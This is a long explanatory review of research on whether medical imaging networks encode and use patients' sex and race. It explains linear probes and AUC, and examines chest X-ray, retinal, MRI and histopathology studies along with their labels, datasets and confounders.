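# Do medical imaging models encode patients' sex and ethnicity?

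## What does it mean for an imaging model to encode sex or ethnicity?

A medical imaging model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a scan and outputs the probability of one or more diseases. Developers train it on large archives of past scans, each labelled with what a radiologist found. The labels need not include sex or race, but the scans carry information about both. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans with high accuracy, a task radiologists generally consider impossible.

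That result concerns the images. It doesn't show whether a network trained only to find disease also encodes sex or race in its internal numbers or, if so, whether its diagnoses depend on them. Gichoya and colleagues cited previously published gaps in diagnostic accuracy alongside models' ability to recognise race, and wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. That may be true, but a model could recognise race and also be less accurate for some groups without the first causing the second.

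### From scan to diagnosis

Much of the chest X-ray research uses a convolutional network called DenseNet-121. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, tried four network designs for detecting chest conditions and got their best results with this one. Its layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern. Early layers pick up edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The grid of positions shrinks along the way. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) lists the stages for a standard photograph as 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7. The network then averages each filter's response over the last grid, which leaves 1,024 numbers per image.

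These 1,024 numbers are the features, or latent representation, and the part of the network that computes them is the backbone. What remains is a single prediction layer. For each disease it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄·x₁₀₂₄ + b

A fixed function, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained such a network with 14 outputs, one per label, so its prediction layer has 14 × 1,024 = 14,336 weights. All 14 outputs use the same features, so the features normally contain more information than any one diagnosis needs.

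Training adjusts the backbone and the prediction layer together, and nobody assigns a meaning to any feature. Researchers can't look up a feature labeled "sex", so they have to test indirectly what information the features contain.

### Probes and AUC

Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small new classifier trained to predict a property such as the patient's sex from the model's features alone. They freeze the backbone, run every scan through it, and train the probe on the features it produces. Glocker and colleagues do this by replacing the disease prediction layer with a new one trained to predict sex or race. If the new layer predicts sex better than chance on patients it was not trained on, the features encode sex.

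A linear probe is a sensible choice here because it only takes a weighted sum of the features, like the disease prediction layer it replaces. That layer could also have picked up whatever the probe recovers if training had given it different weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that when a probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

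Researchers mostly report a probe's success as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose a probe gives five patients a score for being female. The three women get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two men get 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one woman and one man (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a probe that ranks every woman above every man gets 1.0.

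Accuracy is misleading when one group is small. If 7% of scans come from Black patients, a classifier that labels every scan "not Black" is right 93% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5. Glocker and colleagues compute an AUC for each of three racial groups by comparing that group with the other two combined.

### Encoded and used

A toy network has two features instead of 1,024. Feature x₁ is 1 when there is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and −1 when there is none. Feature x₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men. Two models share this backbone but have different prediction layers. Model P scores effusion as 2·x₁ + 0·x₂, and model Q scores it as 2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂.

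| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | Model P: score (probability) | Model Q: score (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with fluid | 1 | 1 | 2 (88%) | 2.5 (92%) |
| Man with fluid | 1 | 0 | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
| Woman without fluid | −1 | 1 | −2 (12%) | −1.5 (18%) |
| Man without fluid | −1 | 0 | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) |

A probe for sex reaches an AUC of 1.0 on both models by putting its weight on x₂. The result is the same because the probe's only input is the features, which are identical in the two models. Both models therefore encode sex, but only model Q uses it. Model P gives a woman and a man with the same lungs the same score, while model Q adds 0.5 to every woman's score. A hospital that used model Q and followed up every scan above 15% would call back the healthy woman but not the healthy man.

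*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of how language researchers use probes, found an assumption in earlier work that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, while a more complex probe may find features the model doesn't use. The example also counts against this assumption, because the linear probe is perfectly accurate but model P doesn't use the feature the probe finds.

In practice, x₁ is unlikely to be entirely free of information about sex. Suppose x₁ is 0.25 lower in women than in men with the same amount of fluid. Model P then scores women 0.5 too low, even though it puts zero weight on x₂, and model Q's extra 0.5 exactly cancels this error. Model Q, which uses the sex feature, would therefore be the one that treats equally ill men and women alike. So evidence that a model uses sex is not automatically evidence of harm. Glocker and colleagues note that some research on fairness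 reaches a similar view, that a fair model may sometimes need to use group characteristics.

Glocker and colleagues describe the general situation with three scenarios, which they illustrate by sorting coloured shapes, once by colour and once by shape.

- **Scenario A, nothing shared.** Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour needs to keep only x₁, and a probe for shape then fails.
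- **Scenario B, shared features only.** Both tasks need both features but combine them differently. For instance, colour might depend on x₁ + x₂ and shape on x₁ − x₂. Knowing an object's colour says nothing about its shape, yet a probe for shape succeeds perfectly once it has learned its own weights.
- **Scenario C, shared features and outputs.** Colour and shape go together in the data, so solving one task at least partly solves the other.

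Model P matches scenario B, because a probe recovers sex but the disease output is unrelated to it. If the backbone had dropped x₂ altogether, this would be scenario A. Model Q is partway towards scenario C. The scores in the table are enough to show the difference, because model P's effusion score predicts sex with an AUC of 0.5 and model Q's with an AUC of 0.75.

A probe that fails can rule out scenarios B and C, but one that succeeds cannot tell them apart. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive probe result a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model using the information, and compare it to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. Even a very high AUC does not distinguish the two scenarios, since a perfect AUC is possible under scenario B. Consistent with this, *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) compared several medical vision models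 and found that how much demographic information a model encoded did not predict how much it relied on that information.

Probing is still useful because it narrows down where a model might use demographic information. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) applies the same reasoning to microscope images of tissue. It treats the places where demographic information can be recovered as the places where a model could use it, and where that use can be tested directly.

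### What the labels record

A probe for sex or race is trained on the labels in hospital records, so its result reflects how the hospital recorded these attributes as much as the attributes themselves.

The patient details for one of the main X-ray collections come from the hospital database MIMIC-IV, which stores sex as a single letter in a column called "gender". MIMIC's documentation defines this as the patient's "genotypical sex" but doesn't describe any genetic test. Glocker and colleagues call the same information "biological sex", but "recorded sex" is a safer description.

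Race is harder to define. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct, formed by how other people see a person and how that person self-identifies. They distinguish it from genetic ancestry, which is descent as shown in DNA, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. They also argue that race is the right thing to study when the concern is discrimination, because biased decisions follow from perceived identity and doctors rarely have a patient's ancestry data. A network that predicts race from an X-ray is therefore predicting a social category from something in the image that correlates with it.

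Papers describe these labels as self-reported, which is true only to the extent that somebody asked the patient. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, review studies in which hospital clerks filled in race from a patient's surname or appearance. In one survey of two New York clinics, 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other identified themselves differently from their registration record. Another study compared the records of patients admitted to two different hospitals. Black and White patients usually had the same race in both, but agreement for all other groups was very low. In MIMIC-IV, race comes from the administrative admissions system, and MIMIC's documentation warns that the entry may change from one stay to the next. (The same page lists the column as "race" and then describes it as "ethnicity".)

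Random mistakes in the labels pull a measured AUC towards 0.5, so they would make encoding look weaker than it is. If the mistakes are systematic, for example because a clerk judged race by appearance, then a network that predicts the label is partly predicting the clerk's judgement.

"Ethnicity" has a narrow meaning in most of this research. The US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) 1997 standards used one question for race, with five categories, and another for ethnicity, with two: "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino". The 2024 revision of OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* merged the questions and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. Agencies have until March 2029 to comply, and OMB (2026) postponed the deadline for their action plans to March 2027, so hospital data in the new format will not be available for a while.

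Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded this group in different ways. They also left out groups that were too small to analyse, such as Native American patients, and kept three categories: Asian, Black and White. Later work has mostly followed them. Glocker and colleagues reused the same patients, and *AI alignment in medical imaging* also kept only these three labels, to balance the classes and stabilise training. There is therefore little evidence about patients outside the three groups, or about ethnicity as people in other countries use the word.

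### The two main datasets

Most of the chest X-ray results come from two public collections. CheXpert, which Irvin and colleagues released, holds 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The other, MIMIC-CXR (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016.

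The disease labels are also imperfect. Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that searches each radiology report for 14 observations: 12 abnormalities, the presence of support devices such as tubes, and "no finding". A disease network therefore learns to predict the labels that this program extracted from radiologists' reports.

Restricting the data to three racial groups removes many patients. In the version of CheXpert that Gichoya and colleagues used, 28% of patients had their race listed as unknown, a figure that probably includes people whose recorded race fell outside the three categories. The samples that remain look like this:

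| Glocker and colleagues' samples | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 42,884 | 43,209 |
| Scans | 127,118 | 183,207 |
| Scans from White patients | 78% | 77% |
| Scans from Asian patients | 15% | 4% |
| Scans from Black patients | 7% | 19% |
| Scans from female patients | 41% | 47% |
| Average age, White / Black | 64 / 56 | 66 / 61 |
| Scans with pleural effusion, White / Black | 41% / 33% | 27% / 16% |

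Some of the groups are small. Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test set has only 562 Asian patients. Each collection also comes from a single hospital system. *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025) reports that the shares of various non-White groups among the Boston hospital's admitted patients are 45% to 75% lower than in the surrounding community. For ethnicity in the US sense, CheXpert has become the more useful of the two collections. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) added separate fields for race and ethnicity, along with details such as insurance type.

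The last two rows of the table show that Black patients in both samples are younger and less often have pleural effusion, so a probe may recover some information about race through age or illness. The difference in illness also affects disease scores. A flawless detector that outputs 1 for every MIMIC-CXR scan with effusion and 0 for every other scan would distinguish White from Black patients with an AUC of about 0.56, because 27% of White patients' scans show effusion, compared with 16% of Black patients' scans. A difference in disease scores between groups is therefore not enough to show that a model uses race. The comparison has to be between patients with the same disease status and, ideally, similar age.

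## Can networks predict sex and ethnicity from scans when trained to do so?

The most direct way to test whether a scan contains information about sex or race is to train a network to predict it. Researchers take the kind of network used to detect disease and train it with patients' recorded sex or race as the labels. Training usually adjusts every weight, in the backbone as well as the prediction layer. A probe is more limited because it can only use features the network learned for another task.

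If a network trained to predict sex or race from scans succeeds, the scans contain that information. A network trained to detect disease might still discard most of it, because that training doesn't directly push the backbone to keep it. Failure is harder to interpret, because more training data or a different network might have worked.

### Sex

An early result that drew wide attention came from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 were volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the rest came from EyePACS, a US company that provides screening for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 both in 12,026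 other UK Biobank participants and in 999 other EyePACS patients. Because the test photographs came from the same two sources as the training data, these results don't show how well the networks would do on photographs from other sources.

The journal version appeared in 2018. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. Other groups later found the same effect, but with lower scores. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from the university eye clinic in Bern, Switzerland, and reached an AUC of 0.80. Given one photograph from a woman and one from a man, their network ranked the two in the wrong order one time in five, compared with about one in 33 for Poplin and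 colleagues' network.

Differences in the photographs probably explain much of the difference in results. Munk and colleagues kept every image regardless of quality, and many of their patients had serious eye disease. Poplin and colleagues' photographs all showed the centre of the retina, including the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the area of sharpest vision). Munk and colleagues checked 260 of their network's predictions by hand. The network was right for 145 of the 206 images (70%) in which the optic disc and macula were both clearly visible, but for only 25 of the other 54, which is no better than guessing. Poplin and colleagues also trained their network on more than twenty times as many patients.

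Two other studies report results between these. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a network with software that requires no programming. They trained it on 175,825 UK Biobank photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) also reports an AUC of 0.93 from single photographs, rising to 0.95 when the researchers averaged over both eyes.

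Munk and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining images. They also tested optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image cross-sections of the retina. The AUC was 0.84 for a single cross-section, 0.90 for a full set of 49, and 0.95 for sets in which every cross-section looked healthy. The AUC for retinal images therefore depends on how many images the network receives per patient and how healthy the eyes are.

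Chest X-rays make the task easier. In a 2021 study cited by Gichoya and colleagues, Yi and colleagues trained networks on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. One network reached an AUC of 1.0 for sex on X-rays it hadn't seen, and 0.98 on 662 X-rays from China. Another, for children's X-rays only, reached 0.91.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, had already found much the same in three other groups of patients. Their AUC for sex was 1.00 in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 1,000 test patients from each. It was 0.96 in a group of 1,296 patients admitted to one hospital with acute respiratory failure, even though the training set had fewer than 1,000 patients. The researchers call the result somewhat surprising from a clinician's perspective, because people find the task difficult.

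### Race in US hospitals

Gichoya and colleagues carried out the main study of race. They started with three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta with 90,518 patients. Black patients make up 47% of the Emory collection, 17% of MIMIC-CXR and 5% of CheXpert. The researchers trained networks on each collection to predict whether a patient's recorded race was Asian, Black or White, and tested them in two ways.

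Internal validation tests a network on patients who weren't used in training but come from the same collection. External validation tests it on patients from a different collection, which matters because a network can learn patterns specific to one hospital. Suppose a hospital X-rays most of its Black patients on one machine, and that machine leaves a slightly darker border on the image. A network could then predict race from the border and do very well in internal validation, but this rule would fail at a hospital with different machines.

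The AUCs for one network design, a convolutional network called ResNet-34, were as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert (internal) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Emory | Emory (internal) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Emory | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
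| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| CheXpert | Emory | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Emory | MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Emory | CheXpert | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The networks keep most of their performance when tested on scans from another hospital, so features specific to one site can't explain much of it. They could explain some, since the AUC usually drops by a few hundredths. The drops are largest for Asian patients at Emory, who make up less than 4% of that collection. One possible reason is that "Asian" covers very different populations, and the mix in Atlanta may differ from the mix in Boston or at Stanford.

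Gichoya and colleagues describe their external tests as covering a range of academic centres and patient populations in the US. If American hospitals share a practice that affects Black and White patients differently, a network could learn that practice and still pass all of these external tests. The researchers checked many possible explanations, such as body size and differences in disease, and none accounted for the result.

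They then repeated the experiment with other kinds of scan, this time only distinguishing Black from White patients:

| Scan | Test data | Patients in dataset | Validation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | National Lung Cancer Screening Trial | 512 | Internal | 0.96 |
| Chest CT | Emory | 560 | External | 0.87 |
| Chest CT | Stanford | 254 | External | 0.90 |
| Mammogram | Emory | 27,160 | Internal | 0.81 |
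| X-ray of the neck (cervical spine) | Emory | 997 | Internal | 0.91 |
| X-ray of the hand | Digital Hand Atlas | 691 | Internal | 0.87 |

The CT and mammogram AUCs come from averaging the network's predictions over all of a patient's images in a study. The AUCs for single CT slices were lower, at 0.92 on the internal test and 0.80 and 0.83 on the external tests. The AUC for single mammogram images was 0.78.

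These results are less certain than the chest X-ray results. The Stanford CT set includes only 23 Black patients. The hand X-ray test used a fifth of 691 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 0.89. Another table in the same paper gives the hand result as 0.91, outside that interval. The paper's abstract lists the mammogram figure among results "sustained under external validation conditions", but its tables show a test on Emory mammograms only, so it is still unclear whether a network can predict race from another hospital's mammograms.

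The comparison with doctors is also less well supported than it sounds. Gichoya and colleagues describe the idea that radiologists can't identify race from a scan as a "widely held, but tacit, belief". The belief may well be right, but none of their listed experiments tested radiologists.

### A weaker result for race

Two years earlier, Jabbour and colleagues had much less success predicting race. In their 1,296 patients with respiratory failure, a network distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). This is better than chance but well below the 0.91 to 0.99 in Gichoya and colleagues' main chest X-ray tests.

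Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method may be responsible. They say Jabbour and colleagues first trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only the final layers on their own patients. Features learned for the first set of labels might work poorly for the second. Gichoya and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the Michigan data.

I would be cautious about this explanation if Jabbour and colleagues' own description is accurate.

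They write that they "initialized" the network on the two large collections, which normally means using the earlier training as a starting point. They don't mention freezing any layers for this test, though they did freeze the backbone in a separate experiment on preventing shortcuts. The networks for sex and obesity also started from the same two collections and reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.91 in the same patients.

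The small sample is a more likely cause. Only 9% of the patients were Black, which leaves about 75 Black patients for training and at most about 23 for testing. The network detected pacemakers with an AUC of 0.97 even though only 9% of the patients had one, but a pacemaker is an obvious metal object. Age is a better comparison, and its AUC was 0.72 in the small group, compared with 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert. Subtler attributes seem to need more patients than this group had.

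Even the 0.66 may be partly due to age. Jabbour and colleagues found that a patient's age alone predicted race in this group with an AUC of 0.61.

On balance, the larger study is better evidence of what a chest X-ray contains. Gichoya and colleagues also argue that because networks learn race so readily, the ability is "likely to be present in many medical image analysis models". Training networks directly to predict race can't establish that. Their review of earlier work mentions a possible counterexample, a network that was designed to grade arthritis from knee X-rays and could not identify patients' race.

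### Ethnicity, and patients outside the United States

The evidence on sex includes the British, Swiss and Chinese data, as well as 172,170 retinal photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore, used in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Few comparable studies examine ethnicity, and some that use the word measure something close to the US race categories.

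Poplin and colleagues report one of the broader results, in a single sentence of their paper. Their networks also predicted ethnicity from retinal photographs, in a British group that was 90% White and an EyePACS group that was 57% Hispanic. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.60 in the British group and 0.75 in the EyePACS group. If the network's guesses in the British group had the same ethnic mix as the participants, chance agreement would be about 0.82, and a kappa of 0.60 would mean that about 93% of the guesses were right. That would be only about three percentage points better than labelling everybody White, which would be right 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

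Khan, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Systemic Health Features from Retinal Fundus Images*, report an AUC of 0.93 for ethnicity in diabetic patients in California. Their two categories were "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", so the second combined Black, Asian and many other patients. They also split the data (1,277 images from 760 people) by image rather than by patient, so one of a person's eyes could be in the training set and the other in the test set. This may have inflated the AUC.

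*AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* (Ridley) reports that a team led by Jason Adleberg in New York trained networks on more than 55,000 chest X-rays. Their performance was high for ethnicity and nearly perfect for gender. The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, whose hospital records combine race and ethnicity in a single field, so the ethnicity result is not clearly separate from race.

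The clearest test of race prediction outside the US used MRI scans of the heart. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, selected 218 Black participants from UK Biobank and paired each with a White participant of the same sex and nearly the same age. A network trained on single images identified the recorded race with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairing rules out age and sex as explanations, but not body size, since the Black participants had a somewhat higher average body mass index (28.6 against 26.9).

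That study and the British half of Poplin and colleagues' result both depend on UK Biobank, which has few participants from ethnic minorities. Lee and colleagues needed scans on which experts had already outlined the heart by hand. Only 109 of the 4,928 people with such scans were Black men, and the study used all of them.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has added related evidence, but few studies have predicted ethnicity directly from scans. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) measured how pigmented the retina is in photographs of 44,320 UK Biobank participants, and applied the same measure to people in Tanzania, Australia and China. On average, Black and Chinese participants in UK Biobank scored more than one standard deviation higher than White participants, after adjustment for factors including skin and hair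 colour. The groups still overlapped widely, so classifying people by pigment alone would put many in the wrong group, although a network could combine pigment with other signs.

The largest recent study used tissue slides instead of scans. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* covers 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. One of its five race categories is "Hispanic or Latino", which includes 47,220 patients. The researchers kept an existing foundation model fixed and trained a classifier on its features, so the method is closer to probing than to training a whole network. The AUC for race averaged 0.66 across 25 organs, with a low of 0.53 for the pancreas and a high of 0.79 for skin. The AUC for sex averaged 0.83 across 19 organs. The race figures average over all five categories, so they don't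 show how well the classifier recognised Hispanic patients.

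## What in the image reveals sex or ethnicity?

A high AUC shows that a network can predict sex or race from an image, but not which cues it uses. To find those cues, some researchers map which parts of an image most affect the network's score. Others remove a possible cue, such as fine detail or differences in illness between groups, and measure how far the AUC falls. For sex, the evidence points towards ordinary anatomy. For race in chest X-rays, researchers have ruled out several simple explanations but haven't found one that accounts for the high AUC.

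### Sex

Jabbour and colleagues guessed that their network recognised women's chest X-rays by the breast tissue. They checked with Grad-CAM, which turns a network's internal responses into a heat map. It weights each filter's last grid of responses by how much that filter raises the score for "female", adds up the grids and stretches the result over the X-ray. In the two examples they print, the map concentrates on the breast tissue and shoulder blades more in the woman's X-ray than in the man's.

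Two images are weak evidence, and heat maps have limits that more examples wouldn't remove. Their resolution is low, because DenseNet-121's last grid is 16 × 16 for the 512 × 512 images in this study, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. They also don't identify which feature of a highlighted area the network responds to. A bright patch over a shoulder blade could reflect the size of the bone, the muscle around it or the way the patient held their arms. Breast tissue is probably not the only cue, because Yi and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.91 on children's X-rays.

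Another of Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps could easily mislead on its own. They trained a network to predict whether a patient had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and the map highlighted bone edges and joints. The network was probably estimating the patient's age from the skeleton, because its AUC was 0.70 and age alone gave the same AUC.

Heat maps are more useful when researchers also alter the highlighted regions, as Lee and colleagues did for race in heart MRI. Their maps were brightest over parts of the body outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, in 42% of test images, over image artefacts in another 50%, and over the heart in only 6%. When they retrained the network on altered images, accuracy fell only from 96% to 91% with the heart blurred, but to 55%, barely better than guessing, with the image cropped tightly around the heart. The network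 therefore relies mostly on cues outside the heart, as the maps suggested. The heart's size, shape or position may also provide some information, because a network given only experts' outlines of the heart reached 74%. Jabbour and colleagues did not run a similar test for breast tissue.

Brain scans give better evidence that anatomy reveals sex. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) used pretrained models to split each scan into an image that keeps the anatomy and a list of numbers describing the contrast, the pattern of brightness that depends on the scanner and its settings. They trained separate networks on each part and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers over the groups, so that guessing gives 0.50. In three datasets, networks predicted sex as well from the anatomy images (0.93 to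 0.96) as from the original scans (0.92 to 0.95), but reached only 0.71 to 0.81 from the contrast numbers.

The researchers had removed the skull from every scan, so the cue is probably in the brain. Brain size is an obvious candidate, since the anatomy images also predicted the volume inside the skull almost perfectly, but the researchers didn't test size on its own.

### Race and patients' characteristics

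Gichoya and colleagues tested explanations for race one at a time. If a network recognises race through body size, for example, then recorded body size should predict race too. They therefore trained simple classifiers on patients' records, without the images. The results for Black patients were:

| Information in the classifier | Patients | AUC from records | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | CheXpert | 0.55 | 0.98 |
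| 14 disease labels | CheXpert | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 14 disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 | 0.99 |

None of the records is nearly as predictive as the images, although the gap is much smaller for mammograms than for chest X-rays. But the records are also cruder measures than the images. BMI is calculated from weight and height alone, so it doesn't distinguish fat from muscle, while an X-ray gives some idea of where each lies. A disease label records whether there is fluid around the lungs, while the image also shows how much. The low AUCs therefore rule out the recorded values as the explanation, but a network could still be measuring the same characteristics more finely from the image.

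Comparing similar patients partly addresses this problem. Within single BMI groups at Emory, the image network's AUCs stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. In MIMIC-CXR scans labelled "no finding", the AUCs were 0.91 for Asian, 0.95 for Black and 0.94 for White patients, all within about 0.03 of the results for the full dataset.

Gichoya and colleagues also compared age groups. They reasoned that social disadvantage might damage health over a lifetime and leave signs that a network could recognise. Race should then be easier to predict in older patients, as Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study. But the AUC for Black patients was slightly lower over the age of 80 (0.93) than under 20 (0.95).

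The published article's summary table lists an AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases, which doesn't fit the article's other results. The main text refers readers to the appendix but doesn't discuss the result or explain how the researchers equalised the diseases. *Reading Race* doesn't include this test.

The AUC of 0.75 has at least two possible explanations. If the researchers equalised the diseases by discarding scans, the training set may have become much smaller, which alone would lower the AUC. If the training set stayed large, much of the race signal would seem to come from differences in illness. The "no finding" result counts against the second explanation, because those patients all have the same disease label and the AUC for Black patients was still 0.95. But the 0.75 is weak evidence for either explanation without knowing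 the size and make-up of the training set. In the abstract, the researchers state that race detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". In the discussion, they are more cautious and accept that a combination of such features could be partly responsible.

Bone density was another candidate, because earlier studies had found higher average density in Black patients than in White patients. Bone is among the brightest parts of an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues capped every pixel at 60% of full brightness, which flattens the differences within the brightest areas, and trained new networks on the capped images. These networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 in CheXpert. This is good evidence against bone density as the main cue, but weaker evidence against bone shape, since the outlines of bones can survive the capping.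 The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't check how much bone remained visible.

### Degraded and partial images

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find where in the image the cue lies. An image can be broken down into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, such as the outline of the chest, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. The researchers converted each MIMIC-CXR image into its frequencies, which form a disc with the lowest at the centre. They kept only the frequencies inside a circle of a chosen diameter (a low-pass filter) or only those outside it (a high-pass filter), converted these back into images, and trained new networks on them.

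With the low-pass filter, performance fell sharply only at a diameter of about 10, where the images were badly blurred. With the high-pass filter, performance remained high for diameters up to 100, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

Banerjee and colleagues report results for narrower frequency ranges, all for White patients. The comparable network reached 0.94 on intact images, 0.86 on frequencies between diameters 10 and 25 alone, and 0.84 on those between 100 and 125 alone. It still reached 0.82 with everything between 10 and 150 removed. The broad shapes and the fine texture therefore each contain enough information to predict race fairly well.

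Lowering the resolution had more effect. These are the AUCs for Black patients in *Reading Race*:

| Width and height in pixels | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 80 | 160 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

An AUC of 0.63 from a 4 × 4 image is less surprising than it sounds, because sixteen grey values can still convey overall brightness, the rough width of the body and the patient's position. It is also close to the AUC of 0.65 that age, sex, disease and body size gave at Emory. The rise from 0.79 to 0.96 as the image grows from 32 to 160 pixels across is harder to explain.

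For the patch experiments, the researchers divided each X-ray into nine equal parts. Removing any one of them left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for White patients, so the cue isn't a marker that staff place in one corner of the image. They also enlarged each part to full size and trained a network on it alone:

| Part of the image | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
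| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The signal is spread widely but unevenly across the image. Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole. That seems accurate for the top row, which usually shows the shoulders and upper lungs, but overstated for the other two rows.

Masking parts of the image gave similar results. A network that scored 0.93 to 0.94 on whole images scored 0.85 to 0.87 when it received only the area outside the lungs, and 0.68 to 0.74 when it received only the lungs. These figures are harder to interpret than the patch results because the network was trained only on intact X-rays. Some of the drop may have occurred because the masked images differed from the training images.

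The same problem affects their tests with added noise, with blurring and with the heat-map regions blocked out. Some of those figures are also inconsistent. For noisy images, the text of both versions gives AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80, while a table in *Reading Race* gives 0.64 to 0.72. Both ranges are above chance. The radiologists who examined the heat maps found no consistent pattern.

### The case for confounders

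A confounder here is a characteristic, such as age or illness, that differs between racial groups and is visible in the scan. A network could predict race by detecting several confounders, without any cue specific to race. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They used ultrasound videos of the heart: 433,469 from 30,762 patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, and 99,909 from Stanford, each from a different patient.

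A network trained at Stanford on one view of the heart predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, its AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view had lower AUCs for race, 0.54 to 0.60, although combining four views raised them to between 0.60 and 0.72.

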